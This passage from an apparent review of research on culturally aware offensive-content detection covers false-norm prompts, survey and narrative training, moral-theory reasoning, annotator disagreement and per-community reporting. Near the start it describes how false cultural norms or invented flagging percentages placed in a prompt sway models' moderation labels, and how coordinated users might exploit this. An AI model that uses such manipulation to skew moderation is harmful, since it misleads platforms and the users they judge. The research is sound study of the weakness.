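| Country and correct norm | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Country and false norm | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

Naming the country reduced the advantage of five English-speaking countries over the rest from 22–26 points to 7–9. Adding a false norm made the advice worse than giving the model no information about the country. When the researchers stopped Llama and Gemma from using the false norm internally, accuracy returned to about the level with the country alone, so the models could often still produce the right answer.

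A moderation system that retrieves a bad web page could change a correct judgement to a wrong one. Masud and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave models invented figures for the percentage of people who had labelled a post hateful. The figures influenced the models' labels, so a group of users could perhaps get a post removed by flagging it together.

Arif and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training the models on examples that contained false norms. The share of answers that matched the guide then rose to between 85% and 93% even when the prompt stated a false norm, including for countries left out of the training. However, a model that has learned to distrust such statements might also correct users who are right about their own families, such as an Indonesian who says that hers opens presents immediately.

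### Training on surveys or stories

Developers can also train a model on material about a culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, did this with small models for ten cultures, defined mainly by language, and tested them on 68,607 texts labelled for offensiveness. Training on World Values Survey answers raised the average F1 of a basic version of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.24 to 0.27, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.28 in a version already trained to follow instructions. The gain may have had little to do with culture, because the basic version's share of unusable answers also fell, from 20% to 15%.

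If training had taught each model its own culture's norms, the Korean model should have done best on Korean texts and the Turkish model on Turkish texts. The researchers measured this with a score that reaches 1 only if every model is the best for its own culture. The instruction-following Llama scored 0.76, and its Korean and Turkish versions had evidently learned much the same thing.

Survey answers may be too abstract to help a model judge specific cases. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, gave a values questionnaire to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, then asked them which values mattered most in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a person's own answers are such a weak guide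 to their priorities in a concrete situation, a country's average answers are unlikely to help a model much in recognising what people there find insulting.

Adding short scenarios about everyday etiquette to the survey data raised Llama's F1 from 0.30 (0.28 in another of the paper's tables) to 0.41, and its cultural distinctiveness score from 0.76 to 0.89. But the F1 of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B changed by less than 0.01, and adding Wikipedia articles as well made all three models less distinctive again. Training within language clusters and translating labelled texts have given clearer gains, though both can pass on the original annotators' habits.

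### Reasoning from moral theories

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 37 ideas from philosophy and psychology, such as deontology and care ethics. The model picks the ideas that suit a dilemma, then reasons from them in the user's language. To test this, the researchers made MCLASH, a set of 1,852 situations in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. A model adapted the English situations to each culture instead of just translating them, and native speakers corrected the results. In Korean, for example, Amazon might become Naver, a Korean internet company.

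The menu alone did not reliably improve results. On MCLASH, it lowered the F1 of Qwen3 4B by 0.1 points out of 100 and that of Gemma 3 4B by 3.8, and raised that of Qwen3 8B by 0.6. The researchers then had the models practise on invented dilemmas and trained them on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. With both the menu and this training, the three models scored 3.7 points higher on average than they had originally.

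Most of that gain seems to come from the training. Without the menu, the trained Qwen3 4B scored 61.4, up from 58.8 before training. With the menu, it scored only slightly higher, at 62.8.

The researchers also argue that the most useful ideas in each language reflect its speakers' culture. Contractarianism, which treats moral rules as a kind of agreement, helped in Korean and Chinese, and they connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But contractarianism is usually traced to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, so they could have explained the result just as easily if it had helped most in English.

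Each MCLASH question describes a character's values and asks whether that person would find an action acceptable. This also makes MCLASH easier than detection in one important way, because the model doesn't have to work out what the person values. A model labelling the invented post about the daughter who left home would get no such description.

### Local annotators and their disagreements

If the reference labels come from the wrong people, making a model match them more closely will increase the skew. Local annotators also notice mistakes that outsiders would miss. When Indonesians checked the test sentences for *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a hate speech test for Southeast Asian languages, they found unnatural word-for-word translations and insults that don't work in Indonesian. The checkers came from Jakarta and Surabaya and did not always agree. For example, the word *dan* ("and") sounds too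 formal in Jakarta but not in Surabaya.

Native speakers can still be a narrow group. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), three native speakers per language labelled the tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. All nine were postgraduate computer science students in their twenties. The Urdu speakers' majority label for a tweet may differ from the one a shopkeeper in Lahore would choose.

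Recruiting people by age, sex or ethnicity doesn't guarantee a range of views either. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed a dataset of offensiveness ratings and found that no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect of its own. An earlier analysis of the same data did find such effects. The results may differ because the newer analysis accounted for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Researchers therefore need several people from each group, such as women over sixty, to tell the group's view from an individual's.

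They also need to keep each person's answer. Suppose that five annotators from each of two communities judge two posts, and that these numbers of them find the posts offensive:

| | First community | Second community | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Post B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

A majority vote labels both posts offensive and hides the disagreement. Recording that 60% found each post offensive is better, and researchers can train a model to predict that percentage. But only separate counts for each community show that the disagreement over post A is between the two communities, while the disagreement over post B is within each of them.

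Asking a model several times is no substitute for recording disagreement among annotators. In the Korean test, three copies of GPT-4o all gave the same answer on 38 comments that the Korean annotators had disagreed about. Even with good records of disagreement, a platform still has to decide whether to remove post A. If it employs a moderator who knows the community concerned, it could send such posts to that person.

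### What an average hides

The offensiveness test by Adilazuarda and colleagues shows why researchers should report results for each community. These are the F1 scores of the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on survey answers:

| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.120 | 0.172 |
| Bengali | 0.171 | 0.220 |
| Chinese | 0.328 | 0.383 |
| English | 0.149 | 0.199 |
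| German | 0.238 | 0.293 |
| Greek | 0.382 | 0.361 |
| Korean | 0.261 | 0.327 |
| Portuguese | 0.199 | 0.202 |
| Spanish | 0.310 | 0.279 |
| Turkish | 0.220 | 0.286 |
| Average | 0.238 | 0.272 |

A developer who saw only the average would adopt the new version, which is worse for Greek and Spanish speakers. Likewise, we know that cultural prompting failed for Finland and Taiwan only because Tao and colleagues published results for every country.

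A useful report would also separate missed offensive posts from harmless posts wrongly flagged, and break results down more finely than by language where possible. The Spanish row covers both Argentina and Mexico, so results could have improved for one country and worsened for the other.

A model's performance is difficult to measure for small communities. If a test contains 20 offensive posts from one community and a model finds 16 of them, its recall is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Platforms often don't know which community a user belongs to, and a user from a persecuted minority may have good reason not to tell them.

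### Can country prompts produce stereotypes?

Asking a model for a country's average view risks producing a stereotype, such as that every Indian father cares about family honour. When Yao and colleagues had models simulate members of the four Asian cultures, the simulated groups differed less from one another than the real ones did. The models matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, the models were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued.

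However, models still have cultural defaults when the country is left out. GPT-4o's default values resembled Finland's, and Arif and colleagues found that models given no country behaved much as if the situation were in the United States. The model will make assumptions about the writer either way, but the risk of stereotyping is lower if it uses the country to interpret words and references, and infers the writer's values from the post itself.

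### Does anyone speak for a whole culture?

A country label can hide disagreement among the people it covers. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that Singaporean annotators agreed with one another about hate speech less often than they agreed with Americans. In the questionnaire used by Yao and colleagues, the average difference was 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between the four cultures. The gap between cultures might be larger if the sample included a wider range of them, because China, Japan and South Korea share Confucian influences.

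This is a strong argument against asking one expert for "the Korean view", but only a weak argument against recruiting Koreans, because even small random samples from a culture represented it better than full samples from the other cultures did. A label also doesn't have to represent everyone in a culture. "Seven of ten annotators from Seoul and Busan found this offensive" is a modest claim, and readers can judge how far to generalise it.

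### Local norms and local minorities

If most people in a country see nothing hateful in a joke that calls gay men a disease, a model that follows the local norm will leave the joke up, even though gay people there belong to the culture too. Eren and colleagues describe research that found a similar trade-off, in which models less aligned with WEIRD populations gave more culturally varied answers, but those answers were more likely to conflict with human rights principles.

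Moderators need local knowledge because outsiders may miss an attack on a minority, as with the meme about New Year in Cologne. That does not mean they should adopt the local majority's tolerance. A platform can ask local readers what a joke means and whom it targets, then apply the same rule in every country against attacking people for who they are. Defenders of local norms can object that such a rule is often an American company's standard. Someone has to set the rule, and people will dispute it, but they can at least read it and argue about it openly.

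Researchers who only want to describe opinion can report the minority's labels next to the majority's without choosing between them, but they need annotators from the minority. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, gay annotators could be in danger if they identify themselves, so the dataset may lack labels from the people whom anti-gay jokes attack.
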